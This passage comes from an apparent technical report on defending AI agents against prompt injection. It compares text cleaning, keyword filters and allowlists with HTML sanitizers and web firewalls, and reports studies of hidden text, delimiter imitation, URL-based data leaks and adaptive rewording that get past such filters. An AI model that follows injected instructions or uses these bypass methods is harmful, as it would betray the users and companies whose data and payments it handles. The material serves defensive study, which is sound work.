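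A PDF file contains instructions for drawing a page, and its text layer (the words that a program can copy out) may not match what a reader sees. Programs such as the test pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* extract only this layer, so they pick up white text on a white background and get nothing from a scanned invoice without a text layer. Rendering the page and running character recognition on the image gets closer to what a person would read, but it can misread a digit in an account number.

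The character rules have to run on the extracted text, even if they have already run on the HTML. A web page can write any character as a numeric code made of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. Normalization leaves the code alone, and so does a list of banned characters, and then the HTML parser converts it into the character itself. For the purchasing assistant, a workable order would be:

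1. Undo the transport encoding once, with a strict decoder.
2. Parse the HTML or PDF, and drop comments, scripts and known kinds of hidden element.
3. Output only the remaining text.
4. Delete the banned characters and normalize to NFC, repeating both until neither changes anything.
5. Give the result to the model without converting it again.

The loop in step 4 ends only when neither operation changes the text, so the final text contains no banned characters and is in normal form.

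Lin and colleagues use a similar sequence. Their filter strips hidden characters and comments, applies NFKC, searches for known attack phrases and sends suspicious passages to a second model. Their full system reduced attack success by about 42% on average compared with no protection, but it also restricts tools and checks each action, so we can't tell from this figure how much the cleaning contributed.

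### How HTML sanitizers failed

Web developers have long cleaned HTML by fixed rules to prevent cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run in other people's browsers, for example by posting it in a comment on a shop's website. A sanitizer lets customers use bold text and links in their comments while removing anything that could run code.

The crudest sanitizers are denylists. Klein's slides for *Parse Me Baby One More Time* show, as a bad example, one that deletes parentheses, single quotation marks and the word "alert". HTML has so many ways to run code that nobody can keep such a list complete. Developers still kept writing their own sanitizers, partly because browsers didn't include one, as Klein, Barber and colleagues noted in *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* in 2022.

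Better sanitizers use an allowlist of tags. They parse the HTML into a tree of elements, remove every element not on the list, and write the tree back out as text. This removes unfamiliar elements by default, so the developer no longer has to predict every attack.

The browser, however, then parses that text a second time. Browsers repair faulty HTML, and the repairs can move elements. If a page puts a text box directly inside a table, where it isn't allowed, the browser moves the box in front of the table. The parsing rules also change inside embedded drawings and mathematical formulas. If the sanitizer gets one of these rules wrong, it may let a passage through as harmless text, which the browser may then read as code. Security researchers call this a mutation attack. The earliest cases came from browsers that parsed the same fragment twice, and browser makers fixed those. Later cases come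 from differences between two parsers. According to SonarSource, mutation attacks have affected the well-known sanitizers DOMPurify, Mozilla's Bleach and Google Caja, as well as Google Search.

### Eleven sanitizers and 12 million fragments

In *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024), Klein and Johns measured how common these gaps are. They generated 12 million HTML fragments that are difficult to parse, each containing a small piece of test code. They ran every fragment through 11 sanitizers written for JavaScript, .NET, PHP, Ruby and Java, then opened the results in three browsers and counted it as a sanitizer failure if the test code ran.

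Their automated search got past nine of the 11 sanitizers. Six failed with their default settings, and three more failed only with relaxed settings that allowed extra tags. Allowing one or two extra tags was usually enough, and real websites often do that. In 19,843 cases, a harmless fragment became dangerous only because a sanitizer had cleaned it.

All 11 sanitizers also removed harmless markup. Klein and Johns compared each sanitizer's parse tree with the browser's, using a score that is 1 when the trees are identical and 0 when they share no branches. The table gives the scores against Chrome for six of the sanitizers, with the number of fragments whose test code still ran after cleaning.

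| Sanitizer | Similarity to Chrome's tree | Failures, default settings | Failures, relaxed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | 0.94 | 0 | 2,178 |
| HtmlSanitizer | 0.90 | 0 | 966 |
| DOMPurify | 0.87 | 0 | 341 |
| sanitize-html | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| loofah | 0.22 | 0 | No such settings |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | 0.15 | 5,080 | 34,384 |

These scores come from fragments chosen to cause trouble, and ordinary web pages would produce higher ones. Surprisingly, sanitize-html and loofah, the two sanitizers that nobody bypassed in this study, were poor at parsing. They were safe because they encoded everything they took for text, so a browser could only display it. When they misread a passage, they garbled the page, but the passage could not run. Klein and Johns estimate that encoding text this way would have prevented all but two of the 16 flaws they list.

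So accurate parsing is not the same as safety. Klein and Johns conclude that a server-side sanitizer cannot be both accurate and secure, because it doesn't know which browser will open the page or where on the page the fragment will go, and both affect how the browser parses it. Firefox departed from the HTML standard in one respect during the study, so a sanitizer that followed the standard perfectly would have left Firefox users exposed. The maintainer of Bleach had already given up on that project because the parser it depended on was no longer maintained.

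HotCRP, which runs paper submissions for many security conferences, was one of the affected websites. Klein found that an attacker could have used the same kind of flaw to collect its users' passwords.

### DOMPurify and the browsers' own sanitizer

DOMPurify is probably the best-known of the 11, and its record in 2026 suggests that the problem persists. In March, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0540* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported that one of DOMPurify's rules had left out five types of element. Later that month, OSV's *GHSA-h8r8-wccr-v5f2* (2026) described a mutation attack that is possible when a website inserts the cleaned HTML into a part of the page with different parsing rules. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65914* (2026), from July, appears to describe the same flaw under another number, so counting advisories would overstate the number of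 flaws.

Other flaws had less to do with parsing. Lutra Security's *DOMPurify has a SAFE_FOR_TEMPLATES bypass in RETURN_DOM mode* (2026) describes a filter that worked when DOMPurify returned text but not when it returned a tree. stack.watch's *Dompurify Cure53 Dompurify* lists two more flaws from July, in which a cleaning step missed certain elements. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Dompurify package* includes one that an earlier security fix didn't close. Popular software attracts more scrutiny, so a less widely used sanitizer with no advisories isn't necessarily safer. But developers who rely on DOMPurify have to keep updating it.

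On a server, updating DOMPurify alone may not be enough, because it has no browser there and uses a separate parser, usually a library called jsdom. Klein and Johns found that an older version of jsdom reintroduced a vulnerability in DOMPurify's default settings, and installing a new DOMPurify did not replace the old jsdom. Projects at Mozilla and Grafana Labs had the vulnerable combination.

Browser makers have since tried to remove the cause. Braun, in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* (2025), explains the design of the Sanitizer API, a cleaning function inside the browser that he helped specify. An earlier version took a string and returned a cleaned string, as DOMPurify does. The developers dropped it because the browser would have had to parse the cleaned string again, possibly under different rules. In the final version, a website gives the browser the untrusted HTML and the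 place on the page where it belongs. The browser parses the HTML once, by the rules for that place, removes what is not allowed and inserts the resulting tree. The function returns nothing, so there is no cleaned string to misuse.

Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the standardized Sanitizer API, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*. It was released on February 24, 2026, according to Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API*. Chrome and Edge support the API from version 146, but Safari does not support it, according to web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API*. The list of allowed elements can still contain mistakes, but this design leaves no second parse for an attacker to exploit.

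### A language model has no specified parser

The history of HTML sanitizers suggests that cleaning is reliable when the sanitizer and the program that uses its output use the same parser. The two sanitizers that survived Klein and Johns's test suggest a second approach, which is to produce output so simple that different parsers are unlikely to interpret it differently.

Neither carries over fully to a language model. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens by fixed rules, so a filter can be certain which characters the model receives, but no specification defines how the model will interpret them. A browser skips a comment because the HTML standard requires it to, whereas a model receives the comment's words along with all the others, and whether it acts on them depends on its training.

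Encoding fails for the same reason. It protects a browser because the browser must display encoded text rather than run it, but a model has no such separation between displaying and running. Encoding would have prevented most of the flaws in the sanitizer study, but it doesn't stop an injection from working, because a model can read an encoded sentence about as well as a plain one.

Models also differ from one another more than browsers do. Graves found that when the models had tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed one type of invisible text about 70% of the time and almost never followed another, while Claude Opus 4 followed the second type every time. Browser makers can treat such a difference as a bug because a written standard defines the correct behavior, but models have no such standard.

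A developer could ask the same model to clean the text before the agent reads it, so that the filter and the agent would come close to sharing a parser. But the attacker's words might steer the cleaning model too.

Deletion still works, because a character or comment that the filter removes completely can't affect the model. Fixed cleaning is therefore useful for removing anything that a developer can describe by its form and doesn't need.

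### Plain sentences

Even if the cleaning works perfectly and the model receives only visible text in normal form, with no markup or strange characters, an attacker can still write to it in plain English. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that attacks placed in comments and product reviews work against all agents that use websites, whether they read a page's source, a screenshot or both. Agents that use screenshots can also read words inside images, which HTML and Unicode rules can't filter.

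Some developers have written rules that filter sentences by their wording. *SPILLWAY* (2026) includes a sanitizer that uses no model and removes, among other things, text that addresses the agent about its task. One of its rules looks for the markers that a benchmark places around its injections. This should help the sanitizer's score on that benchmark, but a real attacker has no reason to use those markers.

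Another of its rules removes any claim that a payee's bank account has changed, along with the new account details. In effect, the purchasing assistant would refuse every change of account, genuine or not. The buyer should at least find out that a notice arrived.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces every untrusted part of a web page with a labeled placeholder, such as "review" or "advertisement", instead of trying to clean the text. The agent knows that a review exists but never reads it. An injection in a masked review cannot reach the model, however well the attacker writes it, as long as the program correctly identifies which parts of the page are untrusted. But the agent also can't tell a buyer what other customers thought of a product.

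## Blocking known attack patterns: the record of web application firewalls

Rules that block text by its wording have a long record in web security. A web application firewall inspects each request before it reaches a website and blocks those that look like attacks, such as SQL injection or cross-site scripting. Most rely largely on a denylist of known attack patterns. A developer who writes a list of forbidden phrases for supplier emails is building the same kind of filter, so the published error rates of firewalls give some idea of what to expect.

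### Rules and scores

A firewall first parses a request into fields, such as the web address, the cookies and the contents of each form box, and then checks them against its rules. A rule has four parts, as Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) explain in *WAFFLED*. A furniture shop might use this one:

- **Field:** the text in the search box
- **Operator:** contains
- **Value:** "DROP TABLE", a database command that deletes a table
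- **Action:** block the request

If the comparison ignores capital letters, this rule also blocks a customer who types "drop table" while looking for a table with folding leaves.

The OWASP Core Rule Set, a free collection of rules that volunteers maintain, blocks requests by a total score instead of acting on each match separately. The open-source firewalls ModSecurity and Coraza can load it, and Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare use it in their commercial products. Version 4.0.0 has 319 rules, according to *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024). Each rule has a score for how serious the attack would be: 5 for critical, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. The firewall adds up the scores of all the rules a request matches and blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold, usually 5. At that threshold, one critical match is enough to block a request, and so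 are a warning and a notice together, but two notices are not.

### Four levels of paranoia

An administrator also chooses how many rules to switch on by picking one of the rule set's four "paranoia levels", each of which includes all the rules of the levels below it. According to OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels*, level 1 should hardly ever flag a harmless request and suits any website. Level 2 is for sites with real customer data, such as an online shop, and level 3 is for online banking. Level 4 detects almost every possible attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic.

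The administrator deals with false alarms by writing exclusions, which switch off a rule for a particular page or form field. At level 4 this can take many weeks. If nobody writes them, the firewall blocks ordinary visitors, and the company may turn off the whole rule set.

OWASP CRS advises against choosing a high level and raising the threshold to compensate, because some kinds of attack match only one rule. These attacks can never score more than 5, so a firewall with a threshold of 10 would never block them. The project instead suggests running the next level's rules without counting their scores. The administrator can then find the false alarms in the log and write exclusions before those rules affect any visitor.

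The volunteers make a similar trade-off whenever they consider a new rule. Michela (2025), in *False Negatives, False Positives*, describes a report that thousands of requests with SQL in a header had got past the rules. A colleague extended four rules to cover that header. At level 2, the extended rules caught 82% of the requests but also flagged harmless ones. The team decided against the change for the time being, partly because the supposed attacks looked like random garbage that would not have worked on any database. Even so, Michela says the project generally prefers false positives to missed attacks, and believes that most commercial products do the opposite.

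### Error rates, with and without machine learning

Scano and colleagues measured how well ModSecurity detects SQL injection at each level, using 5,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless requests. For each level, they set the threshold so that the firewall flagged 1% of the harmless requests. They then replaced the experts' scores with weights that a model had learned from 40,000 other examples. The model received only a list of the rules each request had matched, so it could change only how much each match counted.

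| Paranoia level | SQL injection rules switched on | Attacks detected, experts' scores | Attacks detected, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 51 | 75.5% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 58 | 68.6% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 60 | 68.6% | 99.4% |

The learned weights in the table come from logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The study's two other model types performed about as well.

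The experts' version gets worse as rules are added because the extra rules also match harmless requests. Keeping false positives at 1% then requires a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through. At a fixed threshold, extra rules can't let more attacks through, because they only add to a request's score, so level 4 blocks everything that level 1 blocks. A company that leaves the threshold at 5 will instead get more false alarms as it adds rules.

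The learned weights avoid this by discounting rules that often match harmless requests. One version gave 18 of the 60 rules no weight. At level 1, however, learning the weights made no difference, which suggests that the 20 basic rules don't contain enough information for any weighting to do better.

These rates depend heavily on the traffic. A companion study, *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023), also used a dataset whose harmless examples were themselves database queries, which are harder to tell from SQL injection than what most visitors type. On that dataset, the experts' scores detected only 61% to 67% of attacks at the same false positive rate, and level 2 did best. An older paper, *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* (2018), reports a false positive rate close to 40% in some cases for the rule set. That figure predates version 4, which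 moved rules between levels, according to the OWASP CRS migration guide (2026).

More rules also don't help if none of them covers the attack. *Experimental Study of ModSecurity Web Application Firewalls* (Sobola, Zavarsky and Butakov, 2020) reports a small test of version 3.2 in which one SQL injection got past level 1 but not the higher levels, and an attack through an uploaded file got past all four.

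### When the attacker adapts

Floris and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack. An automated tool reworded each SQL injection without changing what it did, querying the firewall up to 2,000 times to find a version that scored lower. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate with all the rules switched on. The harmless requests in the first dataset come from real websites, and those in the second are the generated database queries.

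| Detector | Website requests: ordinary attacks | Website requests: adaptive attacks | Database queries: ordinary attacks | Database queries: adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' scores | 75.7% | 30.9% | 61.0% | 39.1% |
| Learned weights | 99.5% | 88.9% | 86.6% | 60.6% |
| Learned weights, with adaptive attacks in the training data | 99.6% | 94.0% | 84.1% | 79.9% |

Machine learning improved on the experts' scores in every column, and training on adaptive attacks reversed much of the attacker's gain. Another type of model with learned weights held up less well than the one in the table, falling to about 70% on the website requests before the extra training. The scores in the last row may also be somewhat too high, because the same tool produced the adaptive attacks for both training and testing. An attacker with a different tool might do better.

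A firewall can also learn what normal requests look like and refuse everything else. *WAPP* (2026) tests a system that writes such allowlists from live traffic and runs them behind the Core Rule Set. They blocked attacks that the Core Rule Set had let through and had no false positives on fields such as ID numbers, but on free-text fields they blocked 33% to 47% of legitimate entries. Attackers can also corrupt an allowlist by sending malicious requests while the system is learning. Without safeguards, the allowlist for a user name field admitted half of the test attacks once 0.5% of the training traffic was malicious.

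### Requests that two programs parse differently

All these detectors, trained or not, depend on the firewall parsing the request correctly. If the firewall looks for the contents of a form field in the wrong place, the rules never run on the text that the website will use, so neither the experts' scores nor the learned weights can help. This mismatch between parsers, called a parser differential, also defeated many HTML sanitizers.

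Akhavani and colleagues searched for such disagreements in five firewalls: AWS WAF, Microsoft's Azure WAF, Google Cloud Armor, Cloudflare's firewall and ModSecurity. They placed small websites built with six common web frameworks behind these firewalls. They started with a simple attack that every firewall blocked in its ordinary form, then generated 373,670 requests that kept the attack unchanged but varied the structure of the request around it.

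They counted a bypass only if the request got through the firewall and the website's framework then extracted the attack intact. The second condition excluded the many malformed requests that the firewalls let through but no website could have used. Counting those would have classified more than half of the altered requests as successes.

The search produced 1,207 confirmed bypasses, of which 557 used JSON, 351 used multipart (the format for web forms with file uploads) and 299 used XML. There were fewer distinct weaknesses than this, because the total counts each combination of firewall and framework separately. The bypasses fall into 24 classes. They affected four of the five firewalls. The paper's abstract attributes them to all five, but its results list AWS WAF as not bypassed, and a later passage confirms that no attack on it succeeded.

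The paper's remedy is a proxy, a program that sits in front of the firewall and checks each request with a strict parser built from the official standard. The proxy rejects requests that don't follow the standard and rewrites the rest in one standard form, so that the firewall and the website should both find the same structure. This is close to what LangSec recommends.

Akhavani and colleagues tested the proxy on only 63 of the 1,207 bypasses, all of them multipart, though the abstract reports that it dealt with every bypass. The proxy rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. The proxy also accepted all the valid requests they took from the test suites of three software projects. But it can't process JSON or XML, which account for 856 of the bypasses. The result for AWS is some further evidence that careful parsing works.

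Google paid a reward for the findings, Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and ModSecurity acknowledged the bypasses. Microsoft said it was replacing the rule set in the study with a newer one, version 2.1, that was not vulnerable. It now recommends version 2.2.

### Buying time

Companies still use firewalls despite the many known ways past them, partly because most attacks on websites are not adaptive. Attackers often use scanners, programs that try a stored list of attacks on one site after another. Branco, Cogo and Medeiros (2026), in *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System*, note that a scanner sends the same inputs whatever the website does. A denylist works well here because a rule that stops an attack once will stop every identical copy. In a test in *FlowSH* (2026), ModSecurity blocked 792 of 901 malicious inputs from one scanner, or about 88%.

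Firewalls also protect a website while its developers repair it. When someone publishes a flaw in a popular program, thousands of sites may be vulnerable until their owners install an update. A firewall company can write one rule that blocks attempts to use the flaw and send it to all its customers. Security engineers call this virtual patching. Cloudflare advertises that it does this rapidly, and contrasts its own rules with the Core Rule Set, which changes more slowly. Cloudflare has an interest in making this comparison, but a central rule does have an advantage over thousands of separate updates.

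Michela calls firewalls a "first line of defence" against generic attacks and expects administrators to add other layers behind them. That seems about right. A firewall that stops 88% of a scanner's inputs at little cost is worth having, as long as nobody delays fixing the underlying vulnerability because of it.

### Keyword rules for injected instructions

Some developers now apply the same method to prompts, with rules that search for phrases typical of injected instructions. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a set of such rules from the open-source tool prompt-shield on several public datasets.

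| Dataset | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, attacks submitted to a Microsoft challenge | 978 of 1,000 | None in the sample |
| AgentDojo, attackers' goals and ordinary tasks | 17 of 35 | 11 of 97 |
| deepset, mostly reworded attacks | 1 of 60 | 0 of 56 |
| NotInject, harmless texts with attack-like vocabulary | None in the dataset | 3 of 339 |

The same rules caught 98% of the attacks in LLMail-Inject and 2% of those in deepset. Munirathinam attributes this to wording. Most of the LLMail-Inject attacks directly tell the model to override its instructions, which the rules are written to detect, while the deepset attacks use paraphrases. Across three other benchmarks, with 8,276 attacks in total, the rules caught about 92% of explicit overrides but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections that contained no such words. Munirathinam develops the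 tool and used these rules as the baseline for newer methods, so a better list might score higher, but its writer would still have to anticipate the attacker's wording.

One of the newer methods matches synonyms as well as exact phrases. It raised the number of reworded attacks detected from 1 to 14 of 60, but it also raised the number of harmless NotInject texts flagged from 3 to 13 of 339. When an attacker who knew the method adapted 20 attacks to it, the number detected fell from 19 to 0. Adaptive attacks also reduced detection by the firewall rules, though less severely, and 20 attacks is a small sample.

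A keyword list would protect the purchasing assistant best against attackers who send the same text to thousands of companies. When such a text becomes public, the company can add it to the list the same day. The list would not catch the fraudulent notice that Norland Paper has changed its bank.

### Where the comparison fails

Like web application firewalls, keyword rules for prompts stop only what is on their list, and they interpret text differently from the program they protect. For example, a list of English phrases doesn't match the same instructions in Portuguese, but the language model can understand both.

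The comparison is too generous to keyword rules in other respects. An SQL injection works only if it is valid SQL when it reaches the database, which limits how far an attacker can reword it and gives the defender something to check. Besides matching text, the Core Rule Set uses a parser that recognizes SQL injection by its structure, according to OWASP CRS's *FAQs*. An injected instruction doesn't have to follow any such grammar, so a developer also can't build an equivalent of the strict proxy, which needs an official standard to enforce.

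Harmless text is also harder to tell from an attack when an AI agent is reading emails. Few customers have any reason to type a database command into a search box, so a firewall can treat one as suspicious. But suppliers' emails are full of requests and instructions, such as "Please pay by Friday" or "Disregard our previous invoice". The second is normal after a billing mistake, but its wording is close to what keyword rules are meant to catch.

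A firewall protects a website until somebody repairs the code. SQL injection is now rare, which David C attributes to better defaults and better ways of writing software that followed a decade of break-ins. A company that blocks a phrase in its suppliers' emails can't expect a similar repair, because the model reading them will still be vulnerable to the same attack in different words.

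## Admitting only listed sources and fixed fields

An allowlist blocks anything its author didn't anticipate, even if it's harmless. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, describes allowlists as usually more reliable than denylists, especially against people who craft input to get past a check. The purchasing assistant could use allowlists to limit whose text it reads, which web addresses it opens and what values it accepts from a document.

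### Listed senders and websites

The company already has a register of suppliers. A program can check each email's sender address against the register and keep emails from unlisted addresses out of the agent's context. The check doesn't depend on the email's wording, so an attacker with an unlisted address gains nothing by rephrasing.

But the rule only checks who sent an email, and other people may have written parts of it. A clerk at Norland Paper might forward a note from a courier, or reply at the top of a long thread with text from several other companies. Email from a thief who has broken into Norland's mailbox also passes. The rule inconveniences new suppliers most, because their first email has to wait until somebody registers them.

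Listing websites is less effective, because many good websites contain a lot of text written by strangers. If the company lists a large marketplace, it also admits the marketplace's reviews, sellers' descriptions and advertisements. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* counts content as untrusted if the page's owner can't vouch for it, wherever it came from. By that standard, much of a typical product page is untrusted even when the marketplace is honest. The company could list only suppliers' own catalog pages, where outsiders can't post, or find a way to admit only parts of a page.

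### Listed link destinations

Opening a link sends information as well as fetching it. The website receives the full address that the agent requested and usually logs it. If injected text gets the assistant to request an address that includes the price Norland has agreed to, whoever runs the website can read the price in the log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that the user may never notice, because an agent can make such a request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link.

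OpenAI found that a list of trusted websites was insufficient for ChatGPT for two reasons. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a listed site and end on an attacker's. A strict list also causes frequent warnings because the web is so large, and people learn to click through them. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards, asks websites to forward visitors only to listed destinations, but an agent's developer can't make other people's websites comply.

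ChatGPT therefore checks the exact address. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before the agent opens an address automatically, the program looks it up in the crawler's index. An address in the index existed independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's private data. If the address isn't there, the program either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user. OpenAI uses the same check for navigation in its Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to a website that has asked OpenAI not to catalog it.

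OpenAI claims only that this check keeps the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address. A page that passes can still contain an injection. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, calls the check a significant improvement but notes that small amounts of data can still leak through addresses already in the index. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. The post suggests that agents shouldn't open the same address twice in one session. It also says that OpenAI's first version of the check, from December 2023, was at one point missing from the macOS and iOS apps.

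Restricting sources is easier for the purchasing assistant than for ChatGPT, because the assistant needs only the suppliers' catalogs and the company's own systems. The company can list those sources and check every address in a chain of redirects against the list.

A listed destination may still pass data on to someone else. Willison (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents send email to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside websites, and opening a message could leak data to those websites. He also describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Cowork leaked files even though, by default, it allowed outgoing web traffic only to a set list of destinations. Any listed site where strangers can have accounts carries a similar risk, because data may reach an attacker without leaving the site.

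### Fields instead of text

Developers can also restrict the values that untrusted content can supply. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* advises programmers to convert a visitor's input, where possible, to a form that cannot contain a command (a date, a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list) before using it in a database query.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents. One model reads the untrusted content but cannot control the agent's actions. It may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list vetted by the developer. A second model receives those values instead of the text and chooses the actions. The developer must also limit the length of any list of values, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a message.

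Three agents were each built in two versions, one that read the untrusted text directly and one that received only typed fields. The shopping and scheduling agents used GPT-4o, and the bug fixer used GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Typed fields | Benign utility, free text | Benign utility, typed fields | Attack success, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
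| Meeting scheduler | Time slots from a fixed list | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Bug fixer | Type of bug, file number, line numbers | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

With typed fields, no attack succeeded against any of the three agents. The scheduler and the shopping agent performed as well as before, because they needed only a time slot or a score from the text. The bug fixer succeeded about a third less often. Its tasks came from real bug reports, where the written explanation is often the useful part. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find fields that worked even this well.

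The zeros apply only to injected instructions. The defenses aren't meant to stop false information of the right type, but the shopping agent is partly protected from it because it uses the median review score, which one dishonest review among twenty hardly changes.

### A schema for supplier invoices

A schema is a list of the fields a program will accept, with a type and a rule for each. The company could extend the small invoice grammar of number, amount and due date like this:

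| Field | Type | Check by code | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Choice from the register | Matches the sender's address | Write from a supplier's stolen mailbox |
| Invoice number | "INV-" and six digits | Not already paid | Invent an unused number |
| Order number | Whole number | An unpaid order from this supplier | Name the wrong unpaid order |
| Amount | Up to 999,999.99 | Equals the amount of the order | Bill for goods that never arrived |
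| Due date | Date | Within the next 90 days | Ask for payment too early |
| Other content in the email | Yes or no | "Yes" sends the email to a person | Cause a false "no" |

MDN distinguishes syntactic validation, which checks that a value has the right format, from semantic validation, which checks that it is within expected bounds. An invoice needs both, and then a comparison with the company's records. Suppose the company ordered paper for $1,260.00 and an invoice arrives for $12,600.00. The amount has the right format and is below the allowed maximum, so only the comparison with the order catches the error. If the company allows a difference of 5% for shipping, an attacker can still bill up to $63.00 more than the order without failing any check.

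The schema deliberately has no field for a bank account. The assistant always pays the account on file, so nothing in an invoice can redirect the money. A supplier that has changed its bank has to go through a person.

An attacker can still encode some information in the fields. The invoice number has a million possible values, the amount about 100 million and the due date 91, for a total of roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ combinations. That is 53 bits, enough to encode about 11 letters. Once the order and the amount have to match the company's records, only the invoice number and the due date are largely free, which leaves about 26 bits, or five letters. The model would also have to decode the letters before they could do any harm, and the risk is far smaller than that of letting it read a paragraph.

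How the fields are filled in also matters. If Norland types the values into a web form, ordinary code can copy them. If Norland sends PDFs in its own layout, a model probably has to extract the values, and text in the PDF can mislead the model into returning false values that still have the correct types.

This approach leaves out whatever doesn't fit the schema. For example, a note that half the paper will arrive next month affects what the company should pay now, but the schema has no place for it. The last field exists to send such cases to a person, though it will also send many irrelevant ones, such as friendly remarks about the weather.

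### Why escaping works for databases

Some text has to get through whole, and programmers have traditionally escaped it. Suppose a database query contains a supplier's name between single quotation marks, and the supplier is O'Hara Paper. The apostrophe would end the name after the "O", and the database would try to interpret the rest as SQL. An escaping routine doubles the apostrophe:

`'O''Hara Paper'`

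The database's parser has a fixed rule that two of these marks in a row stand for one character within the text, so it finds the end of the name where the program put it. OWASP still strongly discourages relying on escaping and prefers parameterized queries, because the details of escaping differ between databases and OWASP can't guarantee that it will stop every injection.

Tool outputs often arrive as JSON, which requires quotation marks within a value to be escaped, but nothing forces a language model to apply that rule when it reads them. An escaped quotation mark looks much like an ordinary one, so the model may mistake it for the end of an email's body and treat what follows as a new field, or a new email, that the mail service supplied.

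### How often models misread the boundaries

Choi and colleagues measured how often this happens. They wrote 157 test cases with seven kinds of tool output, including emails, calendar events, shared files and web pages. Most of the JSON came from real services, with the personal details changed. Six models had to answer simple questions about the data, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. In the attacks, an untrusted field contained inexact imitations of delimiters, the marks that separate records and fields, such as quotation marks and brackets. A JSON parser would treat these imitations as plain text. An attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's data as the answer.

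All six models were vulnerable. On JSON, attacks succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases. GPT-5.2 misread five kinds of imitation at similar rates, from 35.8% to 43.3%. Attacks that didn't form a valid structure succeeded less often, but still in 11.8% to 20.0% of cases across the models.

The study then tested two defenses. The first strips everything that resembles a delimiter from the untrusted fields. The second makes the trusted field names unpredictable and leaves the content unchanged. Each time it runs, the program adds the same six random characters to every trusted name, so that "amount" might become "amount_q4m8tz", and tells the model to trust only names with that ending. If the characters are lowercase letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possible endings, and an attacker who wrote an email last week can't know which one the program will use today.

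Each cell below gives benign utility first and attack success second, for the JSON cases.

| Model | No defense | Delimiters stripped | Random field names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% / 41.8% | 67.9% / 3.0% | 83.9% / 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.0% / 40.3% | 70.5% / 0.0% | 83.9% / 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% / 34.3% | 71.4% / 0.0% | 74.1% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% / 37.3% | 70.5% / 1.5% | 78.6% / 3.0% |
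| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8% / 31.3% | 69.6% / 1.5% | 83.9% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% / 43.3% | 72.3% / 3.0% | 83.9% / 0.0% |

Both defenses nearly eliminated the attacks. Stripping lowered utility by 10 to 17 points because many characters can pass for a delimiter, so the filter has to remove a wide range of them, including ones that web addresses and file paths need. Random names lowered utility by less than one point for the OpenAI and Google models, but by 5 and 7 points for the two Claude models, so a developer should measure the loss on the model they plan to use.

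The web-page cases used a simplified list of a page's buttons and text, each with an identifier that the agent uses to click on it. In these cases, the random characters replaced the identifiers. The last column gives the success rate when the attacker happened to know the right identifier.

| Model | No defense | Delimiters stripped | Random identifiers | Attack success, identifier known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
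| GPT-5.2 | 97.8% / 100.0% | 68.3% / 8.3% | 97.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.8% / 100.0% | 73.3% / 0.0% | 97.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100.0% / 33.3% | 75.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0% / 60.0% | 77.8% / 26.7% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.8% / 33.3% | 67.2% / 0.0% | 97.8% / 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% / 93.3% | 80.6% / 18.3% | 97.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% |

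Random identifiers were clearly better than stripping. They did not reduce utility, and they stopped every attack as long as they stayed secret. Surprisingly, on JSON the attack success rate was no higher than 3.0% even when the attacker guessed the identifier correctly, but defenders shouldn't rely on that. The sample is also small, apparently about 15 attacks per model, since the undefended success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth. All six models now have successors.

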